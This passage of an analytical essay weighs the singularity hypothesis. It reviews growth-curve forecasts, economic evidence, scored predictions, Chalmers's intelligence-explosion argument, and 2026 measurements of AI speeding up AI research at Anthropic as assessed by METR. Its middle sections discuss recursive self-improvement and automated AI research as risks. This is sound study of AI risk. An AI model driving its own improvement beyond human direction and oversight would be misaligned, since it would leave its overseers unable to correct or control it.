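X is the present size, M is the ceiling, and a sets the speed. While X is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is exponential. Growth is fastest when X reaches half the ceiling, and then it slows. Rabbit populations in a fenced field follow this S-curve, and so do many new products. Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve, but he expects a new one to take over whenever an old one flattens, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. Modis answers that a chain of S-curves is itself part of a larger S-curve.

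Modis and Kurzweil can both be right about the curve's shape and still disagree about how much growth remains, because early data barely constrain the ceiling, M. Modis calculates that an S-curve differs from an exponential by 15 percent only when it has reached 13 percent of its ceiling. Until then, the ceiling could be ten times higher than today's level or a million times higher. Modis narrows the range with a rule of thumb that a process below a tenth of its final size can't yet have a serious impact on society. He concludes that the technologies Kurzweil describes have at most a factor of about fourteen left to grow.

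The rule has failed for computer chips. In 2012 Modis expected transistor counts to grow less than eightfold before levelling off. Large processors then had about 3 billion transistors, so his limit was near 25 billion. Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024 has 208 billion, on two joined pieces of silicon. Modis also thought internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72 percent of the population, but it has since passed 90 percent. He expected use outside America and Europe to stop for a while at 33 percent, but about two-thirds of the whole world was online by 2024. He forecast that US economic growth would slow progressively from 2013, but it averaged about 2.5 percent a year over the following decade, faster than in the decade before.

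Modis also forecast when the next milestones would come. An exponential fitted to his 28 milestones put the next ones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, with infinite change soon after 2022. A logistic curve fitted the same data slightly better and put the next two in 2033 and 2078. In a later update in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reported that the exponential's milestones had not appeared. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) counts AI as a milestone and dates it to 2023, fourteen years later than the exponential predicted and ten years earlier than the logistic did. He has since fitted a new curve to a shorter list of milestones, and now expects the next one around 2050 and expects it to bring less change than AI.

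The infinity predicted for 2022 did not happen. The rest of the test depends on Modis's judgement of what counts, and somebody who included the smartphone would score it differently.

### What the economy shows

Economic output is a better measure than a list of milestones, because nobody has to choose which events to include. Robin Hanson divides the history of economic growth into three modes. While people lived by hunting, the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years. Farming cut the doubling time to about 900 years, and industry has cut it to about fifteen. If the next transition speeds up growth by as much as one of the last two did, the economy will double every three weeks to three months.

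In Hanson's scheme, growth is exponential within each mode and then jumps to a faster rate, so it can accelerate suddenly without ever becoming infinite. But he has only two jumps to reason from, and nobody measured output in the first two modes. Economists infer it largely from population, the series von Foerster used for his failed forecast. Hanson's estimate shows that a sudden acceleration would have precedents, but not that one is due.

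The smooth version of the argument has fit the data poorly since the 1970s. *A Compact Mathematical Model* finds that world output followed a hyperbola from the year 1 to 1973, steeper than the one population followed. On such a curve, the annual growth rate equals two divided by the number of years left before the singularity, so it must pass 10 percent when twenty years are left. Growth fell instead, from nearly 5 percent a year between 1950 and 1973 to about 3 percent in the decades after. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* fits population and economic data to a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. The paper interprets the date as a transition to some new behaviour and suggests that the transition might already have started.

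In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon argues that the great acceleration is over. American output per hour of work grew by 2.8 percent a year from 1920 to 1970 but by only 1.6 percent from 1970 to 2014, even though the second period included the personal computer and the internet. He says electricity, running water and the car changed nearly everything people did, while computers mainly changed entertainment, communication and office work. His figures are strong evidence against Kurzweil's claim that the rate of progress doubled every decade through that period, unless most of the progress went unmeasured. They are weaker evidence about the future, because the computers of those years assisted human thinking rather than replacing it.

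William Nordhaus, who won the Nobel prize for economics in 2018, designed tests for whether that was about to change. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* he asks how easily information can substitute for everything else in the economy. If computing makes up 5 percent of the economy and grows by 50 percent a year, while the rest grows by 2 percent, the economy as a whole grows by 4.4 percent. If computing can replace other inputs, its share rises, and once it reaches half, the economy grows by 26 percent a year. If it can't, its share stays small or shrinks as computing gets cheaper, and the slow sectors limit overall growth.

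On the first path, productivity should accelerate and the share of income that goes to the owners of capital should climb towards 100 percent. Most of Nordhaus's tests came out negative. The capital share was rising, but so slowly that on recent trends it would take about a century to reach the level of a singularity. His tests still apply, but his conclusion is out of date because his data predate the current AI systems.

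In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2026) similarly asks how much more computing people buy when its price falls. If the price halves and people buy twice as much, they spend the same amount as before, and economists say the elasticity of demand is 1. If they buy four times as much, spending doubles and computing takes up a growing share of the economy. If they buy only 40 percent more, spending falls. Quiggin says the elasticity has been so close to 1 for decades that computing's share of the economy has hardly moved.

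He wrote this on 29 November 2026 to introduce his review of Kurzweil's 2005 book. His copy had taken six weeks to reach Australia, about as long as a book would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship, although he could download shelves of other books in minutes. He concluded that progress was extremely fast in computing and slow almost everywhere else. He now thinks AI may transform coding and mathematics and leave many other activities largely unchanged. He cited signs that spending on AI use was flattening and called this outcome "a bit more plausible" than a takeover of the economy, but added that nobody can tell for sure.

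The growth figures support him so far. World output grew by a little over 3 percent in 2025, as it had the year before. American output per hour grew by roughly 2 to 3 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, well above Gordon's 1.6 percent and about the same as in the middle of the twentieth century. That is a welcome recovery, but it is far below the growth of more than 9 percent a year in Anthropic's scenario for 2030. Some executives believe that an acceleration began in 2026, which annual totals would be slow to show. If the figures for 2027 and 2028 look like these, their claim will be hard to defend in any economic sense.

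### Scoring the believers

A dated forecast is right if the event happens in time, wrong if it doesn't, and open until the date arrives.

| Forecaster | Forecast | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962 | Machines that design better machines, 1978 | Wrong |
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine, more probable than not before 2001 | Wrong |
| Moravec, 1988 | Human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010 | Wrong |
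| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence, not before 2005 or after 2030 | Open |
| Moravec, 1998 | Human-level AI by 2040 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Computers pass the Turing test by the end of 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Singularity about 2045 | Open |

Every forecast whose date has passed was too early. Those still open look much more plausible than they would have ten years ago. Many people would count the theoretical physics results that Jack Clark described at the IMF as superhuman ability in that subject. But Vinge, who died in March 2024, expected minds that would take charge of progress, and AI is still uneven enough that people direct most of its work. His forecast window has four years left. In May, Demis Hassabis estimated that AGI was four years away or less, which would mean it arrives by about the window's last year.

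Kurzweil's Turing test forecast has nearly come true, depending on the test. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges hold two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and then say which was which. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, the judges picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass a harder test by 2029, in which each judge gets two hours with every candidate.

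His forecasts outside computing have gone worse. In 2005 he expected that within five to ten years drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. The successful obesity drugs came later and work largely by making people want less food. He also expected machines in the 2020s that could make almost any physical product from cheap raw materials, but nothing like that is close. He expected detailed models of the brain to produce human-level software by the mid-2020s, but the software was developed another way. His record fits Quiggin's description of the world better than it fits his own law, which was supposed to apply to technology in general.

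### Twenty years away

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 257 predictions that volunteers had collected for the Singularity Institute, and found 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of these put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction. In the table, Good's 1962 forecast (16 years ahead), Moravec's 1988 forecast (22 years) and Kurzweil's Turing test forecast (24 years) fit this pattern. A date about twenty years away suits a forecaster because it is near enough to interest people now and far enough away that few of them will hold the forecaster to it.

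Armstrong and Sotala also reported, mistakenly, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and this became the paper's most quoted result. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread a column that described something else.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested Kelly's "Maes–Garreau law", which is often used to mock forecasters and holds that people predict a technology will arrive just in time to save them from death. They estimated how long each forecaster could expect to live and compared that with the predicted date. If the law were true, the predicted dates should have bunched shortly before the expected deaths. They didn't, so wishful thinking about death doesn't explain the forecasts as a whole, though individual cases can still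 fit. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045, and has written at length about how he plans to live that long.

People with a striking date in mind are more likely to publish it, which skews such a collection. Surveys avoid this problem. In four polls from 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom found that the typical respondent gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by a date between 2040 and 2050. The largest survey since is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), for which Grace and her colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. The researchers' combined forecast gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A year earlier, the date for the same question was 2060. According to the firm AIMultiple, the date in more recent surveys is about 2040.

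These forecasts are less reliable than they look, because the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Grace's team also asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and the answer was 2116, 69 years later than the answer for every task. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The gap suggests that respondents had no settled view.

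Researchers have done better on narrow questions, though the dates they predict tend to be too late. In a 2016 survey, they expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026 and to drive a truck by 2027. Chatbots were writing passable essays by early 2023.

### Scoring the sceptics

Sceptics were right to doubt the early enthusiasts. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued the same year that Simon's methods would stall. By 1985 machines still could not do all human work, and Dreyfus's prediction had proved more accurate than Simon's.

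Sceptics who named particular things that machines would not do were often wrong. Douglas Hofstadter wrote in 1979 that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. Eighteen years later, Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat Kasparov. After that match the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. A computer did so nineteen years later. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a skill too complicated to write down as rules. They were right about the rules, but driverless taxis now make that turn every day in several American cities because engineers trained them to do it.

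By the standard in the table, these forecasts failed as clearly as Good's. Believers expected machines to gain the whole of human ability at once and too soon, while sceptics picked one ability, assumed it needed the rest, and gave it too long. The tally is a little unfair to the sceptics, because a machine that wins at Go makes headlines, while another year without a robot that can do plumbing goes unreported. A forecast of "never" also has no date on which it can be confirmed. Kapor did set a date, in a $20,000 bet with Kurzweil that is payable to charity and has three years to run.

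## Does the argument from self-improving machines hold?

A wrong prediction of the singularity's date does little to weaken Good's argument, which describes a mechanism and doesn't depend on any growth curve. If machines can design better machines, their ability could begin to grow very rapidly even after decades of ordinary measured progress. David Chalmers gave the argument its most careful form in his 2010 paper, and many later critics have responded to his version.

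### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers reasons as follows:

1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is, AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, superintelligence will follow soon after.
4. There will therefore be superintelligence before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

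Chalmers supports the opening premise with his argument about simulating a brain and an argument from evolution. Evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to produce it much faster. He admits that evolution may have needed enormous luck, or a history too complicated to repeat. The premise looks much more plausible now than when he wrote, because AI already does expert work in mathematics, physics and programming.

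The step from human-level AI to something better depends on what David Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't improve the method to produce a genius. Copying a brain in software isn't extendible either, since a more exact copy of an ordinary brain is still an ordinary brain. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are probably extendible. Today's AI comes from machine learning, which companies have extended for years with larger networks, more data and better algorithms.

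A critic could resist this premise by suggesting that humans happen to be about as intelligent as anything can be, or as anything humans can build. Chalmers finds both ideas implausible, and the physics test in which an AI model corrected its examiners is evidence against them, at least in one subject.

Every step of Chalmers's argument holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a war, an energy shortage, a ban or a lack of interest. Prinz (2013), a philosopher who finds several faults in Chalmers's reasoning, sees a serious possibility that human life will end before anyone builds such machines. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeater is a lack of motivation. A ban may be hard to sustain. When he discussed the subject at the US military academy at West Point, the consensus was that the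 government would not stop the research, because a foreign power might then succeed first.

American leaders had a version of that argument in September 2026. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Dario Amodei called for regulation and an industry-wide slowdown, Sam Altman wanted AI companies to set their own pace, and President Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax". The list of defeaters makes Chalmers's conclusion easier to defend but less useful as a forecast, because it leaves open whether people will choose to stop.

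### What each improvement buys

The third premise, that AI slightly above human level will lead to AI far above it, is the most important. It relies on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. On this thesis, a machine 10 percent more intelligent than its designers can design one 10 percent more intelligent than itself.

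Suppose the thesis fails, so that each generation gains less than the one before. The table compares three patterns, each starting with a gain of 10 percent.

| Gain in each generation | Ability after 10 generations | Ability reaches 100 times the start |
|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2.6 | at generation 49 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the generation number) | 1.33 | near generation 10^20 |
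| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on (halving) | 1.21 | never |

The machines keep improving forever in all three rows, but only the top row resembles an explosion. When the gains halve each time, ability never rises more than about 21 percent above the start. The Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh makes this objection in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He thinks the record of AI supports it, since most systems improve quickly at first and then get stuck. Walsh expected superhuman machines within thirty or forty years and doubted only that they would improve at a runaway pace.

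Faster machines make little difference in the bottom row, because the gains from even infinitely many generations add up to very little. They matter much more in the top row, where growth is exponential (p = 1 in the growth equation) if each generation takes the same time, but hyperbolic (p above 1) if better machines also finish the next design sooner.

Chalmers replies that a 10 percent improvement is likely to bring breakthroughs worth much more than 10 percent. The difference in ability between Turing and an average person was fairly small, he says, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. This example is weaker than it seems, because Turing worked with other people's mathematics and electronics, and someone with the same brain in 1400 would not have designed a computer. Chalmers also picked a spectacular success and left out the many brilliant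 people who designed nothing.

### Is intelligence one thing?

All of this assumes that machines have a single ability that can increase. Kevin Kelly disputes this in his 2017 essay "The Myth of a Superhuman AI". He argues that intelligence has many dimensions and that no species ranks highest in all of them. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which most people could not do. He therefore considers the phrase "smarter than humans" meaningless. Riemer and Peter made much the same complaint about the claims of July 2026.

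Chalmers had anticipated this objection and restated his argument without the word "intelligence". The restated argument requires two abilities. The first, G, must be one that lets a system with more of it create systems with proportionately more still. The second, H, is something people care about, and it must rise when G rises far enough. For example, if G is the ability to program and H is the ability to reason about science, an explosion in programming ability would bring an explosion in scientific reasoning, whether or not either ability counts as intelligence.

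This answers Kelly well, but it narrows the conclusion. Chalmers concedes that some abilities may not increase with G at all, and he finds the link more plausible for science than for happiness. Machines could become extremely good at writing software without getting any better at settling border disputes.

Walsh raises a different problem about measurement. A quantity that grows exponentially on one scale grows in a straight line on a logarithmic one, so whether intelligence explodes seems to depend on the scale chosen. Chalmers accepts this, and says the argument applies only to scales that fit people's ordinary sense of what counts as much more intelligent. A better solution is to measure something with a natural unit, such as the time it takes to get a given research result, which doesn't depend on how intelligence is scaled.

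Hutter asks what "explode" could mean if intelligence has a maximum. In noughts and crosses, a player who never makes a mistake can't get any better. Chess also has a perfect strategy, though no computer could calculate it. Hutter and Shane Legg defined intelligence in general as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and scored it between zero and one, so it can't explode on their scale. Converting each score I to 1/(1 − I) makes the scale reach infinity, but Hutter doesn't think this relabelling would correspond to anything dramatic.

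A ceiling rules out infinite intelligence, but Hutter believes it is so far above people that they would never notice it. He says he can't exclude the possibility that humans are already close to it. He also suspects that nobody would observe an explosion. If a society of software minds and its surroundings kept speeding up together, its members would feel no change. People outside would see activity too fast to follow, and eventually something that looked like noise. But this applies to the most extreme scenarios, and people would certainly notice a tenfold increase in the rate of new drugs or weapons.

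### Ideas get harder to find, but how fast?

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad makes the case against the third premise that relies most on economics. His main evidence comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, who studied Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The industry kept up that pace from the early 1970s to 2014, but by the end needed 18 times as many researchers. The average researcher's contribution fell by about 7 percent a year. Thorstad sees no reason why machines would escape the same trend.

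Economists describe research with an equation that adds two things to the growth equation. Let A be the quality of a technology and R the amount of research that goes into it:

dA/dt = cR^λ A^(1−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra research helps, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the technology improves. As long as people do the research, R has nothing to do with A. If the technology itself does the research, R grows in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

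dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β)

The exponent p is therefore 1 + λ − β, and growth accelerates if λ is larger than β.

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times while research effort doubled about four times. With λ at 1, that puts β at about 0.2 and p at 1.8. Ideas did get harder to find, but much more slowly than chips improved, so if chips had designed chips, progress would have sped up. Thorstad's best-known figure shows that a fixed number of human researchers could not have sustained Moore's law, but not that self-improvement would fizzle out. Bloom's team found a β of about 3 for the American economy as a whole, which would prevent any explosion, but AI research is more like chip design than like the whole economy.

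Thorstad's second and better argument is that a chip with twice as many transistors is not twice as good at research. In chess and Go, programs have needed exponentially more computing power to make linear progress in playing strength. If research ability works the same way, R grows much more slowly than A, and the calculation above is far too optimistic. But Walsh's point about scales applies here. Chess ratings are built so that a fixed number of extra points always multiplies a player's odds of winning by the same factor, so linear growth in rating is exponential growth in odds. Neither scale measures how much research a machine would get done.

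Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* calls the missing quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment, and argues from two kinds of evidence that it is high. Human brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and evolution made the change in a few million years, apparently without steeply diminishing returns. The paper also cites a 1999 internet chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move. Yudkowsky took the match to show that many ordinary minds are a poor substitute for one better mind. Figures like Bloom's measure what happened when companies hired more researchers, so they may understate what better researchers would do.

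Yudkowsky's evidence from evolution is weaker. It concerns one species, and much of what people can do that chimpanzees can't comes from thousands of years of accumulated culture. Yudkowsky himself presented the size of the return as an open problem and asked for models of it.

Several estimates now exist, and most deal with a software-only explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms on a fixed stock of computers. Hutter thought such an explosion implausible but gave no estimate. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research group, estimated the return as r (λ divided by β), the number of times software doubles in quality each time the total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Their best guess was 1.2, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.6. They thought full automation of AI research would have about a 60 percent chance of producing more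 than three years of progress in one year, and about a 20 percent chance of producing more than ten.

Even an r slightly above the threshold can matter. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and p is 1.1. Suppose that software gets three times as efficient every year when the loop starts. The formula then reaches infinity in about nine years, or in little more than a year if machine researchers make everything go eight times faster from the start. In reality, something else would intervene first. If r is instead 0.8, percentage growth would slow from the beginning. The plausible range for r includes both explosive and slowing growth, so these models can't show whether Chalmers or Thorstad is right.

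### Would the computers run short?

Researchers also need experiments. In 2008, Kelly argued against "thinkism", his name for the belief that enough thought could solve problems such as ageing without slow laboratory work. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) turns this into a small model in which researchers have a list of ideas to test, most of them useless. Intelligence is the probability of going straight to the best idea instead of picking at random, and each test takes the same time regardless of the researcher's intelligence.

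If one idea in ten is good, a researcher who finds the best idea 10 percent of the time, and otherwise picks at random, picks a good one in 19 percent of tests. A researcher who finds the best idea 90 percent of the time picks a good one in 91 percent of tests, and so makes progress 4.8 times as fast. However rare good ideas become, the better researcher can't be more than nine times as fast. In Luuk's simulations, even a researcher who always chose well took 902 units of time when tests were slow, compared with 9.4 when each test took a hundredth as long.

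The ceiling follows largely from how Luuk defines intelligence. His researchers choose from a list and can't invent a cheaper test or learn more from the same data. He accepts that the limit is weaker in purely digital work. Most AI research is digital, though its experiments still take time and use expensive chips.

Economists summarise this problem in one number, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power. Suppose a laboratory's progress depends equally on both, and AI multiplies its researchers a thousandfold while its computing power stays the same. If the elasticity is 2, progress becomes about 270 times as fast. If it is 1, progress becomes about 32 times as fast. If it is 0.5, progress roughly doubles, and even a billion more researchers would add almost nothing.

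Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this number in a 2025 paper, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for the years 2014 to 2024. Their basic model gave an elasticity of about 2.6, which would mean that extra researchers could largely make up for scarce computers. When they allowed for the possibility that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest current models, which get more expensive every year, the elasticity fell to about zero. On that estimate, limited computing power would prevent an explosion.

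Ten years of data from four companies is too little to choose between the two models. The disagreement comes down to whether discoveries made on small AI models still work on large ones. Researchers often find that they do, but not reliably.

### How much of the work does AI do?

Walsh thinks one of the strongest objections is that being good at a task is different from being good at improving at it. Deep learning had improved speech recognition enormously by 2016, but people had made every advance in the deep learning algorithms, with no help from the speech recognisers.

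His example is out of date. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent in early 2025. Anthropic also asks each model it releases to speed up code that trains a small AI system. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The company warns that this result does not mean real training runs go 52 times faster.

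Anthropic also had a group of Claude agents research an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent a week on it and closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer well to full-sized models.

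Choosing what to do next is harder for AI. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had made an unproductive choice, and asked Claude what it would have done instead. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred the first copy's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the suggestion only about 20 percent of the time.

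In September Anthropic published a broader measure, using a scale from the research group Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale. At level 0, AI plays no part in a task. At level 3, it does large portions under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it works with no human involvement. Anthropic used internal records such as Slack messages to put 26 percent of its AI research and development at level 4 in August, and none at level 5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the level 4 figure for March as 1 percent.

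This is a remarkable rise in five months, but a person supervises all the work in that 26 percent, so Claude is not building a quarter of its successor alone. Anthropic also designed the index, which it calls a prototype, and graded itself. The percentage doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go 1.35 times as fast.

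The remaining work may also be the slowest. Anthropic says its staff now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes a later company study that found AI agents spend around 80 percent of their session time waiting for a person to reply.

### How much faster is research going?

Researchers have found it hard to measure the overall effect. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, found that experienced programmers worked 19 percent slower with AI tools but believed they were about 20 percent faster. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI, and the median answer was four times as much. METR (2026) concluded in May that a similar survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports provided little evidence, because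 of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

Experiments have the opposite problem. To measure what AI contributes, researchers need programmers to do some tasks without it, but METR (2026) reported in a February update that programmers were withholding from the study the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. The measured benefit was therefore probably too low.

METR then took another approach in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an 11-week investigation for which Anthropic provided interviews, data on computing and test scores for unreleased models. METR treated how productive the staff said they were as very weak evidence and looked mainly at how fast the models improved. It measured this with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9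 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes around 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. If the 80 percent estimate is right, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is far below the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in October for their newest internal model. Both numbers could be right, because if AI makes half of the work twelve times as fast and doesn't change the rest, the whole goes only 1.85 times as fast.

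The estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The tests mostly have clear answers, so they may overstate progress on messier work. METR also thinks progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, in which case a return to normal would look like acceleration.

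Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that explaining what drives the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap. The excuse is reasonable, but it also suits a company that is about to sell shares.

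Even if the figure is right, a doubled pace is not yet an intelligence explosion. A better tool can double the speed of research once without any further acceleration, which raises c in the growth equation but leaves p unchanged. Good's loop requires the models produced by the faster research to speed it up again. There are some signs of this. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found AI's contribution grew over time. The staff's own estimates of their productivity also doubled within a few months, but METR gives those estimates little weight, and a single year is too short to establish a trend.

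METR's result counts against the more pessimistic of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. If researchers and computers could not substitute for each other at all, and computers were the scarce input, AI assistance could not have sped up progress unless computing power had also grown faster. An elasticity of 0.5 is still consistent with the result, since it allows progress to double before reaching the limit. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times during the investigation and has little confidence in the conclusion.

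The next year or two should help settle the question. If the pace doubles again by the end of 2027, without faster growth in computing or many more human researchers, it will be hard to argue that returns are diminishing. If the pace stays near its present level, experiments or human attention are probably holding it back. The machines don't have to reach level 5 for the test to work. Chalmers noted that the loop could in principle start with a system well below human level overall, as long as it was good at making better systems.

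### What researchers think of the argument

AI researchers were divided about the argument long before anyone could test it. In 2016 Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and they released the results in 2017. One version of the questionnaire described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and makes technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. Respondents rated the chance that this argument was broadly correct.

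| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely | 12% |
| Likely | 17% |
| About even | 21% |
| Unlikely | 24% |
| Quite unlikely | 26% |

Half of them thus gave the argument at least an even chance, more support than its reputation in universities would suggest. Grace's team found much the same split when they repeated the question in their larger survey of autumn 2023. The question set a high bar, since it was about technology in general advancing ten times as fast. Anthropic's doubled pace is far short of that and concerns only AI.

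Researchers' opinions now seem to depend on where they work. Severin Field and two colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from universities and leading AI companies in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics were more doubtful about explosive growth than the company researchers. The latter see unreleased models and unpublished results, but they also chose to work at companies that expect explosive growth, so their agreement is only partly independent evidence.

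The speed-up of 2026 surprised even some specialists. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, who researches AI risk, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Zvi says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes that returns will not diminish, which is the point in dispute.

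## Why do critics say believers overrate what is known about minds?

Every estimate of how fast machines could improve themselves assumes that someone can first build a machine that can do research. Many critics think singularity believers took this for granted. These critics say believers treat building a mind as a large engineering project, as if people already knew the principles and lacked only the hardware or the effort.

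In 1961 NASA had no rocket that could carry people to the Moon, but physicists had known the laws of motion for almost three centuries, and engineers could calculate how much thrust they needed. Critics say that nobody has anything like those laws for minds. If they are right, nobody can use a chart of computer speeds to work out when human-level AI will arrive, because that depends on a discovery whose timing can't be predicted.

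### A brain's worth of computing

The roboticist Hans Moravec made one of the most influential estimates of how much hardware a mind needs. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understand it unusually well, and engineers had already written robot vision programs that do similar work. He calculated as follows:

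1. About a million fibres leave the retina, each reporting edges or movement in one small patch of the image. The retina handles about ten images a second, which makes ten million detections a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second.

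The last step assumes that the whole brain does work of similar difficulty, and that volume is the right way to scale it up. Scaling by neuron count instead would bring the total down to a million MIPS, since Moravec puts 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, a ratio of only 1,000. He recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he had once scaled by neuron count himself and got ten trillion operations a second, a tenth of his later figure.

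Moravec found support for his estimate in Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played chess about as well as Kasparov. At chess, it was equivalent to a general-purpose computer of about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's computing power to chess, but he had no independent measure of that fraction. If Deep Blue had needed ten times as much power, a fraction of one-third would have fitted his estimate just as well.

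The estimate also depends on knowledge that nobody had. Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS allows 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, which he says is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His figure is for very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Engineers had such programs for part of what the retina does, but they didn't know what the groups were doing in most of the brain. Moravec was therefore estimating the computing power needed to run software that did not exist. Even the retina turned out to be more complicated than he supposed, and researchers have since found more than thirty kinds of output signal in the retina of a mouse.

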